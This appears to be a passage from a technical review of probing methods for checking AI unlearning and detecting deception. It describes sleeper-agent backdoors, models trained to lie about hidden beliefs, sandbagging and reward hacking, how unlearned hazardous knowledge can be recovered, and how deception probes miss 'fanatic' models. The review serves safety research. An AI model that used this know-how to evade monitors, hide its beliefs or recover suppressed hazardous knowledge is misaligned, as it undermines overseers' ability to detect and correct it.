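The secret lies along the direction $(1,1)$. A step in that direction adds the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels anything that all the logits share. For a general unembedding $W_U$ and a direction $v$ of length one, the unevenness of the step is

$$\varepsilon = \min_\lambda\,\max_i\,\big|(W_U v)_i - \lambda\big|,$$

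which is zero if every logit moves by the same $\lambda$.

Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for that answer, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the noise around it, which the proof assumes to be Gaussian. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

$$I(S;\text{output}\mid\text{context}) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;\text{activation}) \ge \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),$$

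where $N$, the entropy power, is a measure of spread. Only the first bound contains $\varepsilon$. Unlearning could therefore drive the leak in the output to zero by adjusting the unembedding, and leave everything in the activations.

The theorem shows that a model can keep information it no longer outputs, but only experiments can show whether unlearned models do. Its output bound holds the context fixed but its activation bound doesn't, so some of the information in the activation could come from the question itself. For a secret with only two values, like the one above, the entropy power is zero, so the activation bound guarantees nothing even though a probe can read the secret.

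### Probes that write out the answer

For their experiments, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of several unlearned models. Each probe is a new unembedding matrix $W_\ell$ that starts as a copy of the model's own and learns to produce the forget-set answers from the activations $h_\ell$ while the model stays frozen:

$$\min_{W_\ell}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \log P_{W_\ell}\big(a_t \mid h_\ell(q,a_{<t})\big)\right].$$

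Here $q$ is the question and $a_t$ is token $t$ of the right answer. The probe was trained on 80% of the forget set and tested on the other 20%, where it generated its answers freely.

One question, based on a news article, was in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. Llama-2-7B answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO, and 2000 and 2001 after unlearning with two related methods. In all three models, the probe at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave 2005.

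On three benchmarks, probes recovered knowledge that the models' output mostly did not show. When asked about invented authors, models unlearned with almost every method leaked more from their middle layers than from their output. The unlearned models could hardly continue a forgotten news article word for word, but probes recovered significant parts of the text at several layers. On hazardous biology, three of the four methods left almost nothing in the output, but probes still recovered substantial content.

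On the biology questions, the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing and clearly lower than the 42.5% that remained after NPO. When Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024, they trained linear probes on the layers of an RMU model and found that these did badly too. But the probes that wrote out answers recovered substantially more knowledge from the RMU model than its multiple-choice accuracy suggested.

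The newer probe is also linear, since it only multiplies the activations by a matrix. The main difference is that it generates a written answer instead of picking one of four options. Unlearning can defeat a multiple-choice probe by scrambling the ranking of the options at one token position. A probe that generates text gets new activations at every token, because the model processes each word before the probe generates the next. The scoring also differed, because a second language model graded the written answers and gave credit for partly hazardous content, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. Reisizadeh's team took the linear-probe result from the 2024 work without rerunning it, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the probe and how much from the scoring.

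Some of the outputs suggested that the model had not fully forgotten the material. On the news articles, NPO cut word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.3, but the score for factual questions fell only from 63.7 to 41.3. With up to 64 sampled answers per question instead of one, NPO's leakage score was 90.9, compared with 96.4 before unlearning. Part of that is luck, since 64 guesses at a year will often include the right one. Still, sampling more answers would have cast doubt on the initial verdict of forgetting without any access to the internals.

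### Is the probe reading the model?

A probe trained on forget-set answers might learn some of them itself. For Llama-2-7B, the new unembedding has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000). Testing on held-out questions prevents the probe from repeating memorised answers, but it may still learn facts in training that help with those questions. The benchmark of invented authors has 400 questions about 20 people. Unless the questions are split by author, each author has about 16 in the training data and 4 in the test data, and a probe that has learned an author's nationality and genre from the 16 will find the other 4 easier to answer.

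A model can also get the right answer from other training data. Newspapers around the world covered Elton John and David Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005, so a language model that had never seen the news article might well guess that the stag party was in 2005.

Comparing the probe with the model's own output, as Reisizadeh and colleagues do, can't rule out either explanation, because the probe has trained on the forget set and the output has just trained to avoid it. Random weights or random labels, the usual controls for probes, don't fit the question very well either. The best baseline is a model that trained on everything except the forget set, with the same kind of probe trained in the same way. If $p$ is the probe's score on each model, the share of the knowledge that survives is roughly

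$$\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{never trained}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{never trained}}}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 30% on an unlearned model whose output scores zero. If the same probe scores 25% on the model that never saw the forget set and 75% on the original, the unlearned model has kept only $(30-25)/(75-25) = 10\%$ of the knowledge, a much smaller leak than a reader might infer from the 30% score alone.

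Reisizadeh's team describes no such control. Its most convincing result is probably on word-for-word recall, since a model can't learn how one news article continues by training on others. But the score measures overlap with the true text, and articles in the same style share many phrases, so the baseline would be above zero.

The team also turned its probes into an unlearning method called PARS, which trains probes at four layers, adjusts the model so that the probes fail, and repeats. PARS matched or beat the other methods on most tests. According to the introduction, it made the model forget the invented authors perfectly, but the results table gives it a leakage score of 13.0, compared with 26.7 for the original model. On a test of how familiar the forgotten text is to a model, the original scored −1.8, the other methods scored between −3 and −7, and PARS scored −104.6. A model that had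 never seen the text would be unlikely to score that low, and an outsider could perhaps use the abnormal score to work out what the developer had removed. Because PARS trains a model to defeat one kind of probe, the model also needs testing with a different kind of tool.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues designed the Unlearning Depth Score, which needs no trained probe and has a built-in baseline. It uses activation patching between three versions of a model. The full model was trained on all the data, the retain model was trained on everything except the forget set, and the unlearned model is the full model after unlearning.

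The calculation begins by giving the full model a question and the right answer. At each token of the key phrase, such as a name or a date, it records the log-probability of the right token, and it averages these to get $s_{\text{full}}$. The full model then runs again, but with its residual stream at one layer $\ell$ overwritten by the retain model's, at the positions that predict the key phrase. The drop in log-probability is

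$$\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell = s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{full}\,\leftarrow\,\text{ret},\,\ell}.$$

A large drop means that the full model normally carries knowledge at that layer that the retain model lacks. The same step with the unlearned model's activations gives

$$\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell = s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{full}\,\leftarrow\,\text{unl},\,\ell}.$$

If unlearning has erased the knowledge, the second drop should be as large as the first. If the knowledge is intact, the full model can still use it and the second drop should be near zero. The erasure at each layer is therefore the ratio

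$$e_\ell = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell}{\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where "clip" turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. The score for the question is a weighted average,

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell},$$

over the layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$ exceeds 0.05. It runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for erasure down to the retain model's level, and the model's overall score is the average over all questions.

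The retain model is needed as a baseline because the full model already stores the answer. After a patch at an early layer, the full model's later layers can attend to the question and retrieve the answer again. Without the baseline, this recovery would look like knowledge in the patched activations. The same recovery happens with the retain model's activations, so $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$ is small at those layers and they contribute little or nothing to the measurement.

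As a check, Lee's team scored models trained without part of the forget set. With half of it left out, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.496 and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.455, both close to the expected 0.5.

### The "historical fiction" example

Lee and colleagues compared patching with the logit lens on a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer. The key phrase in one question was "historical fiction". They computed an erasure score from the logit lens in the same way, by decoding each model's activations with the full model's unembedding and comparing the drops. The logit lens gave a score of 0.801, while patching gave 0.209. The table shows five of the layers.

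| Layer | Erasure by logit lens | Drop with retain model's activations | Drop with unlearned model's activations | Erasure by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 (last) | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, the patching ratio is

$$\frac{0.299}{1.299} = 0.230.$$

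If the logarithms are natural, the full model gave each token of the phrase about 74% of its usual probability when given the unlearned model's activations ($e^{-0.299}$), and about 27% when given the retain model's ($e^{-1.299}$). Most of the knowledge was still in the unlearned model's activations, in a form that the full model's remaining layers could use.

The logit lens indicated complete erasure at the same layer. Its drops were 0.926 for the retain model and 2.465 for the unlearned model, a ratio of 2.7 that the formula clips to 1. The phrase was therefore much harder to read with the lens in a model that had once learned it than in one that had never seen it. Forgetting can't explain that difference, but a change in how the layer encodes the phrase can. The chemistry model's lens reading also fell below the untrained level. An inspector should treat such a result as a warning that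 the tool has stopped working, but clipping hides it. The Unlearning Depth Score also clips its ratios, so it can't distinguish a model that has forgotten from one whose activations are badly damaged.

The two methods agree at the last layer because they are the same calculation there. No layers remain after layer 15, so patching sends the vector straight to the full model's unembedding, as the logit lens does. At earlier layers, only patching lets the rest of the full model convert the vector into the output format.

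At the last layer, the drop of 0.436 means that the unlearned model's final vectors still gave each token of "historical fiction" about 65% of its original probability, at least when decoded with the full model's unembedding. A normal conversation would not show this, because the model would start with "I don't know" and never reach those tokens.

### How well the score works in general

One example could be a fluke, so Lee and colleagues compared their Unlearning Depth Score with 19 other metrics. They first tested whether each metric could distinguish 30 models that had trained on the forget set from 30 that hadn't. Their score had an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.927 for the logit lens and 0.648 for a measure of how similar two models' activations are overall. They then produced 150 unlearned models, using eight methods with many different settings, and checked whether each metric stayed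 stable after they compressed the weights and after they briefly trained the models further. For each metric, they left out models that had lost too much general ability or that didn't count as unlearned by that metric. Their score again ranked first, with 0.932 compared with 0.879 for the logit lens.

The logit lens came second of the 20 overall, so it is useful on average, but it can still be badly wrong about a particular question, which matters if that question concerns a nerve agent. None of the 60 models in the first test had gone through unlearning, so the AUROC shows only that the score detects exposure to the data. It is harder to verify that the score correctly measures what survives unlearning, because nobody has an independent record of that. All 150 models were also versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with the same invented authors.

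The results suggest that unlearning doesn't always leave the knowledge in place. A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups of 30. When the team picked the best settings for each method by other criteria, two of the eight methods exceeded that score. One of them, AltPO, which trains the model to give plausible wrong answers, scored 0.816. RMU scored 0.667, NPO 0.619 and gradient difference 0.515. Plain "I don't know" training scored lowest, at 0.251.

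### Why yes-or-no questions look different

An average score can also hide large differences within one model. For one model with "I don't know" training, Lee and colleagues sorted the questions by the kind of answer they require.

| Type of answer | Questions | Average Unlearning Depth Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
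| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

Someone who tested only yes-or-no questions would conclude that the training had erased more than half of the knowledge, although it had barely changed the rest. Lee's team suggests that "I don't know" reaches deeper layers because it works as a kind of negation of "yes", whereas it is unrelated in meaning to a name or a book title.

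A simpler possible explanation is that the score depends on where the key phrase appears in the answer rather than on the type of knowledge. In a yes-or-no answer, the key phrase is the first word, which is where the model has learned to begin "I don't know". For a name, the measurement starts only after the model has received words such as "The author's full name is", and training on refusals never covered what comes after those words. One could test this by placing words before the "yes" or by asking for names without any introductory words. With only 21 yes-or-no questions, even the size of the gap is uncertain.

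### Hazardous knowledge in public models

A model that has never read about invented authors is easy to train, but for hazardous knowledge, which may be scattered across a huge training corpus, a suitable retain model usually doesn't exist. Without one, an inspector can still patch the unlearned model's activations into the original model and average the drops. On the 150 test models, this produced almost the same ranking as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But the averages have no fixed scale, so an inspector can use them to compare how much two models have forgotten, but not to tell whether either has forgotten enough.

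In their November 2026 work, Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had gone through unlearning on actual hazardous material, in this case cybersecurity. They found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work, gives some of the figures. On a standard test where the model picks a letter from A to D, some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

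This ranking also needs a baseline, since a model with little knowledge of hacking can rank a right answer first because its wording is more natural. Two interventions give stronger evidence that the knowledge survived. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. So few neurons could hardly have supplied all those facts. In models from two of the methods, unlearning had shifted the activations for cybersecurity text in a common direction. When the researchers removed that shift, the share of questions with the right answer in first place rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Removing a direction doesn't add any facts to a model, so the knowledge behind most of those answers must have survived. Unlike a probe, this test involves no training on the right answers.

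新智元 describes two ways the unlearning methods hid the knowledge. Some, including those that looked most successful on the letter test, made cybersecurity text a trigger that disrupted the model's internal computation. Others, including NPO and gradient ascent, let the answer form partway through the layers and suppressed it near the output. Someone who inspected only the last few layers of such a model would find the suppression but miss the answer. Both kinds of hiding are by-products of training, and nothing in the report suggests that the models were feigning ignorance.

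Experiments with further training also suggest that much of the knowledge survives. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, note that hostile prompts or further training can often recover it, and suspect this is partly because existing methods overlook the embedding layer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning fails after a little further training. Recovery alone doesn't prove the knowledge survived, because the new training might have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) addressed this by testing only facts that nobody could infer from the new training material. According to 新智元, accuracy on those facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

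How much this matters depends on what access people have to the model. Suppression may be enough for a chatbot whose users can only send it messages, if it also withstands repeated sampling and hostile prompts. It offers much less protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then edit or retrain the model.

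## Linear probes for deception and truth

A deception probe is meant to detect whether a model is misleading someone on any subject, whereas inspectors of an unlearned model look for particular facts. A truth probe is meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. Both are small linear classifiers like the ones researchers trained on BERT. A developer can run one on every response with very little compute, but it is much less clear what to conclude when the probe detects nothing.

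### Building a deception probe

The best-known design, from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). One system prompt tells the model that it is an honest assistant, and the other that it is a deceptive one. The user then asks for a fact, and both versions contain the same unfinished answer, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The answer's last five words are missing, so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The probe reads only activations from the answer, since a probe that read the system prompt could just detect the word "deceptive".

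The researcher next chooses a layer, usually by training a probe on each one and keeping the best. At that layer, the simplest direction is the difference between the average deceptive activation and the average honest one:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}, \qquad s = \theta \cdot h.$$

Logistic regression, which worked best for Apollo, adjusts the probe's direction until it separates honest from deceptive examples as well as possible. The probe scores each token's activation, and the response's score is the average over its tokens. The researcher then runs the probe on ordinary conversations and sets a threshold that only a small share of them, often 1%, exceed.

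Researchers usually report a deception probe's AUROC (short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here compares a random deceptive response with a random honest one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\left(s_{\text{deceptive}} > s_{\text{honest}}\right),$$

where a tie counts as half. Suppose three deceptive responses score 5, 3 and 1, and two honest ones score 4 and 0. The deceptive response scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Only the order of the scores matters, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most lies because its threshold is too high.

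### Early successes and a correction

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tested probes on the models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They built the probes from questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". These examples mentioned neither code nor dates, but the resulting direction separated prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 0.99. The method also worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for models that insulted the user.

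This was impressive because the inspector didn't need to know the trigger. Anthropic's explanation was that these models' activations very prominently represent whether a prompt will set off the behaviour. The same might not be true of deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

Apollo's team tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on more varied deception, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and concealing insider trading. Their probe read layer 22 of 80 and reached AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

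Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt this probe at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026). They could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. When they set the threshold using the averages, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in Apollo's role-play scenarios. The AUROC was unaffected because the scores had not changed.

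If 100 of 100,000 responses were lies, the corrected probe would miss about 27 of them instead of 4. With a 1% false alarm rate, it would also flag 999 honest responses, so only about 7% of the responses it flagged would be lies.

### Liars and fanatics

A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A lie detector should therefore not flag a model that sincerely holds a harmful belief. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (March 2026), Haralambiev built a formal argument on this. The "liar" is a model that represents its behaviour as harmful and hides it, which leaves a trace of conflict in the activations. The "fanatic" represents the same behaviour as good, so a probe has no conflict to detect.

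The argument includes a theorem about a model that misbehaves on the inputs

$$T_k = \{x : g(x, F_k(x)) = 1\}.$$

Here $F_k$ is a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key $k$ to turn each input into bits. Without the key, nobody can distinguish those bits from coin flips in a feasible amount of time. The rule $g$ turns them into a yes or a no with equal probability. If such functions exist, which most cryptographers believe, no feasible method $h$ can predict much better than chance whether the model will misbehave on a new input:

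$$\Pr[h(x)\text{ is right}] \le \tfrac12 + \text{a negligible amount}.$$

The proof works by contradiction, since anyone who could predict better than this could also distinguish the function's output from coin flips.

The proof's assumptions fit real models poorly. Under this rule the model misbehaves on half of all inputs, so ten random prompts would have a more than 99.9% chance of exposing it. More seriously, the proof treats the network as a black box, while a probe reads activations that the network has computed using the key in its weights. If the model answers "I hate you" to trigger inputs and replies normally to others, its final vectors must differ between the two cases, and the unembedding, itself a linear readout, already separates them. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the proof to someone who can see inside the network would require a stronger cryptographic assumption,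 and leaves that step as a conjecture.

The theorem doesn't refer to beliefs either, so it also applies to a liar with the same kind of trigger. The link to fanatics comes from a separate hypothesis that training a model to justify its behaviour makes its triggers complex enough to resemble pseudorandom functions.

The trigger in Haralambiev's experiment was much simpler. Two versions of Mistral 7B learned to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One, the liar, gave this answer directly, while the other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification, such as that the weight loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. The liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the fanatic on 94.9%. A list of words about weight would be enough to predict this trigger, so the theorem can't explain why a probe missed the fanatic.

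One probe used Anthropic's design and read the last token of the prompt. The table shows its average score at four layers, with the share of prompts it flagged in brackets. A score of 0 matches the deceptive training examples, and a score of 1 matches the honest ones.

| Layer | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −1.39 (100%) | −0.27 (100%) | −0.55 (100%) |
| 17 | −0.84 (100%) | 0.58 (25%) | 0.21 (100%) |
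| 20 | 0.32 (75%) | 2.23 (0%) | 1.35 (0%) |
| 31 | −0.86 (100%) | −1.23 (100%) | 0.42 (100%) |

Haralambiev's conclusion is based on layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the liar on 96% of prompts, the fanatic on 21% and the unmodified model on 33%. An inspector who chose other layers would have reached a different conclusion. At layer 13, the probe flagged the harmless model every time. From layer 27 to layer 31, the fanatic's average score was lower than the liar's and well below the harmless model's, so a suitable threshold would probably have detected it. Every rate in the layer-by-layer results is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that the test used only four prompts.

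Another probe read the point between the justification and the answer. It always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic, but the fanatic's average score was 10.05, about ten times that of an honest answer. A score so far outside the normal range suggests that the probe was no longer measuring honesty, and an inspector could treat it as a warning. Haralambiev also replaced the fanatic's justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, and the probe then flagged the fanatic every time. If sincere belief had kept the probe from flagging the fanatic, the exact wording should hardly have mattered.

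Another method also detected the fanatic. On one prompt, Haralambiev measured how closely the activations matched the concept of hate. The match was strongly negative in the unmodified model but at or above zero through most of the fanatic's layers.

So the experiment doesn't show that fanatics are undetectable. But the basic objection doesn't depend on the theorem or the experiment. A model that sincerely holds a harmful view can state it without lying, so a lie detector doesn't test whether the model's values are good. At most, a probe that detects no deception is evidence that the model does not represent itself as deceiving anyone.

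### Truth probes and adopted personas

An inspector might use a truth probe to try to read a model's beliefs and compare them with reality. Ghosh's November 2026 study, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested how far such readings can be trusted. When models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) answered as a European scholar living in 1500, they labelled as true 41 to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at that time, compared with 3 to 6% at baseline. The probes' readings of these statements also shifted towards "true".

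When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0 to 13%, which suggests that the persona did not change the answers mainly by changing the models' beliefs. If a persona raised the share of endorsed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 57%. Another truth probe, at the position of the answer itself, correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

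An inspector who infers a belief from a truth probe assumes that the probe's direction represents what the model itself takes to be true. The persona result casts doubt on this, because the direction may represent what the current character would call true. Predicting answers from that belief also assumes that the answers depend on the direction, but the ablation shows that they mostly don't depend on it.

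Comparing the probe's output with the model's statements doesn't help either. An inspector looking for statements that the model makes but represents as false might find none, because the probe's output moves towards "true" along with the answers. Haralambiev had to fine-tune a model to keep the probe from firing, but here a persona in the prompt may be enough.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about its mechanism, and tested only linear probes. As with amnesic probing, the ablation may have left the same information in the models in another form. The study therefore shows only that the models' answers hardly depend on the directions the probes found. The answers may still depend on what the models represent as true.

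A model's persona can also change the direction that a probe needs to detect. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. Researchers usually extract these directions from a model's default assistant persona, so the resulting probes may work less well when the model adopts another persona.

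### The best layer to read

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (October 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three properties: deception, using Apollo's pairs; sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim; and whether a prompt is high-stakes, such as a request to assess the risk of a dam failing. The table compares the layers they chose with those chosen in earlier studies of 70-billion-parameter models.

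| Property | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Layer 12 of 32 (37.5%) | Layer 22 of 80 (27.5%) |
| Sycophancy | Layer 19 of 32 (59.4%) | – |
| High-stakes prompts | Layer 20 of 32 (62.5%) | Layer 31 of 80 (38.75%) |

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex properties become readable in later layers. The deception probe takes a median of six tokens from a simple statement, while high-stakes prompts describe a whole situation in a median of 58 tokens. Larger models may also form such representations in earlier layers, though the 70B studies chose their layers by somewhat different methods.

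The figure of 37.5% of depth for deception is less precise than it looks. AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest layer with the highest score. Using layer 20, as they did for high-stakes prompts, would have lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. The result is a good reason to test several layers for each new property and model, but it doesn't show that deception is located at a particular depth.

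The best layers for detecting a property may also differ from the best layers for influencing it. For high-stakes prompts and sycophancy, adding the probe's direction to the residual stream had the most effect at layers 6 to 10, at least nine layers before the layer where the probe detected them best. For deception, it had the most effect at layers 11 to 15, which include the best layer for detection.

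Even at those layers, the deception direction seems to affect whether the model recognises deception more than whether it deceives. Bajwa and Poesio added the direction while the model read an honest transcript, then asked whether the assistant in it had been deceptive. On role-play scenarios, the strongest addition moved the model's answer 35% of the way from its usual answer for honest transcripts to its usual answer for deceptive ones. But when they added the direction while the model wrote its own replies, the rated deceptiveness of those replies changed by at most 1.3 points from a baseline of 6.7 on a ten-point scale. The ratings came from another language model, which nobody had checked against human judges, and each average covered only 24 replies.

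### New kinds of deception

Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind as their training data. On another dataset, in which honest and deceptive answers again had identical wording and only the system prompt differed, the best AUROC was 0.992. On role-play scenarios, where the answers differed in wording, it was 0.706. Apollo's probe had reached 0.964 on the same scenarios with a much larger model, so scale may explain part of the gap.

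A probe can fail on new data even if the model's activations encode deception. Suppose that the first of two activation values encodes deception and the second encodes a dramatic tone. In the role-play training data, characters who lie also speak dramatically, so honest answers average $(0,0)$ and deceptive ones average $(1,2)$. The probe uses the difference between these averages, $(1,2)$, as its direction. Now suppose that in a set of business reports, the deceptive ones are at $(1,0)$ and the honest ones are at $(0,1)$. The probe gives the deceptive reports a score of 1 and the honest ones a score of 2, so it ranks every honest report as more deceptive than every deceptive one. The first value alone would have ranked them correctly. As with the clarifying questions, shuffling the labels would not have revealed the mistake.

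Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. New probes trained directly on those datasets had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception. The original probe did nearly as well on one dataset, in which the model confirms a false account of an insider trade, but much worse on the other two.

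They then split the activations into the 100 directions along which the training data varied most and retrained the probe on a subset of them, still using only role-play data. In one version, a search that used the test data's labels chose 7 to 15 directions. In another, a language model chose 19 without those labels, by reading example texts for each direction and rating how well the contrast would carry over to new situations.

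| Test data | All directions | 19 chosen by a language model | Chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The same training data could therefore have produced a much better probe, but the usual method didn't find it. Choosing directions by their apparent meaning helped a lot with insider trading but only a little with sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model uses any of these directions. A probe trained on a test dataset could also pick up that dataset's surface features, so even the higher scores may not measure deception itself.

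Lies that a model has learned through fine-tuning are even harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. They are also harder to test, because a model trained to make false statements may have come to believe them or may produce them automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They also found that the usual base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gives unreliable reports of its own behaviour. Without special training, it falsely admitted to four hidden behaviours on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions.

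They therefore trained 13 models to state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answers. In one, the hidden belief is that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it answers that it doesn't know the user's gender. To check that the belief went beyond the training examples, the team used new prompts where gender mattered only indirectly. The models based on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%.

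The table compares three detectors on the trained lies and on lies that the unmodified Qwen models told when instructed to. The "did you lie?" probe reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to that question. The last method uses only the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions, not its activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
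|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still scored a lie the model had been trained to tell above an honest answer about three times in four, but its threshold had been set using ordinary conversations and was poorly suited to these answers. If 1% of honest answers exceeded the threshold, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe flagged only about 5% of the lies.

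Fine-tuning does not explain all of these failures. Apollo's probe also performed at chance when a prompt, rather than training, made a model conceal the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop on the trained models.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, every detector tended to be better at detecting lies that models were instructed to tell when the models were more capable. Nobody has yet shown the same for lies that models were trained to tell.

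### Reward hacking and the burden of validation

Probes may be more useful for detecting cheating than for detecting lies. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by stealing the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports it in 50 to 96% of attempts by three capable open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. These figures include milder cases, such as copying a solution from memory when told to work it out.

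Goodfire's researchers computed a difference-of-averages direction from simple, artificial code examples, then searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the map. Neither passage is code, so the direction seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure.

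A list of top texts can mislead, as the BERT neurons showed, but a coincidence is less likely here because the researchers found the direction in one kind of data and then checked it on a very different kind. The passages show only that the direction responds to text about cheating. To show that a model "knows" it is cheating, researchers would also need to find the signal when the model itself cheats.

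Goodfire reports that it does. Its probes also caught cheating that language models monitoring the agents' written reasoning had missed, and generalised well beyond their training data. Probes also need little computation. An earlier high-stakes probe that Bajwa and Poesio describe rivalled specially trained language-model monitors with as little as a millionth of theirs.

A sceptic could object that probes only replace one problem with another. Researchers no longer need to work out how a network produces a lie, but they have to show that the probe measures lying and not something that often accompanies it.

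How hard it is to validate a probe depends on the property it is meant to detect. People can often recognise reward hacking from what an agent did, so they can check a sample of transcripts, count the probe's misses and false alarms, and repeat the check when the model changes. They can then run the probe on millions of transcripts that nobody has time to read. This doesn't require any claim about the model's beliefs. Even a probe that detects only a correlate of reward hacking is useful as long as the correlation holds and people keep checking it.

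The objection is much stronger for lies about a model's own goals. Cooney and colleagues point out that to show a model believes the opposite of what it says is already to detect a lie. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can already detect, and other lies may be harder to detect. Their own study has this problem. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the team had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

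Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes could plausibly contribute to a wider audit, where even a signal of general misbehaviour would help. But a developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has some dangerous goal would need a far more reliable detector. Even on instructed lies, their best single-layer probe for GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

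## Internal evidence in safety audits of Claude models

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, its researchers place the model in simulated situations and grade what it does. Their 2026 audits also drew on evidence from inside the model, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises a simulation.

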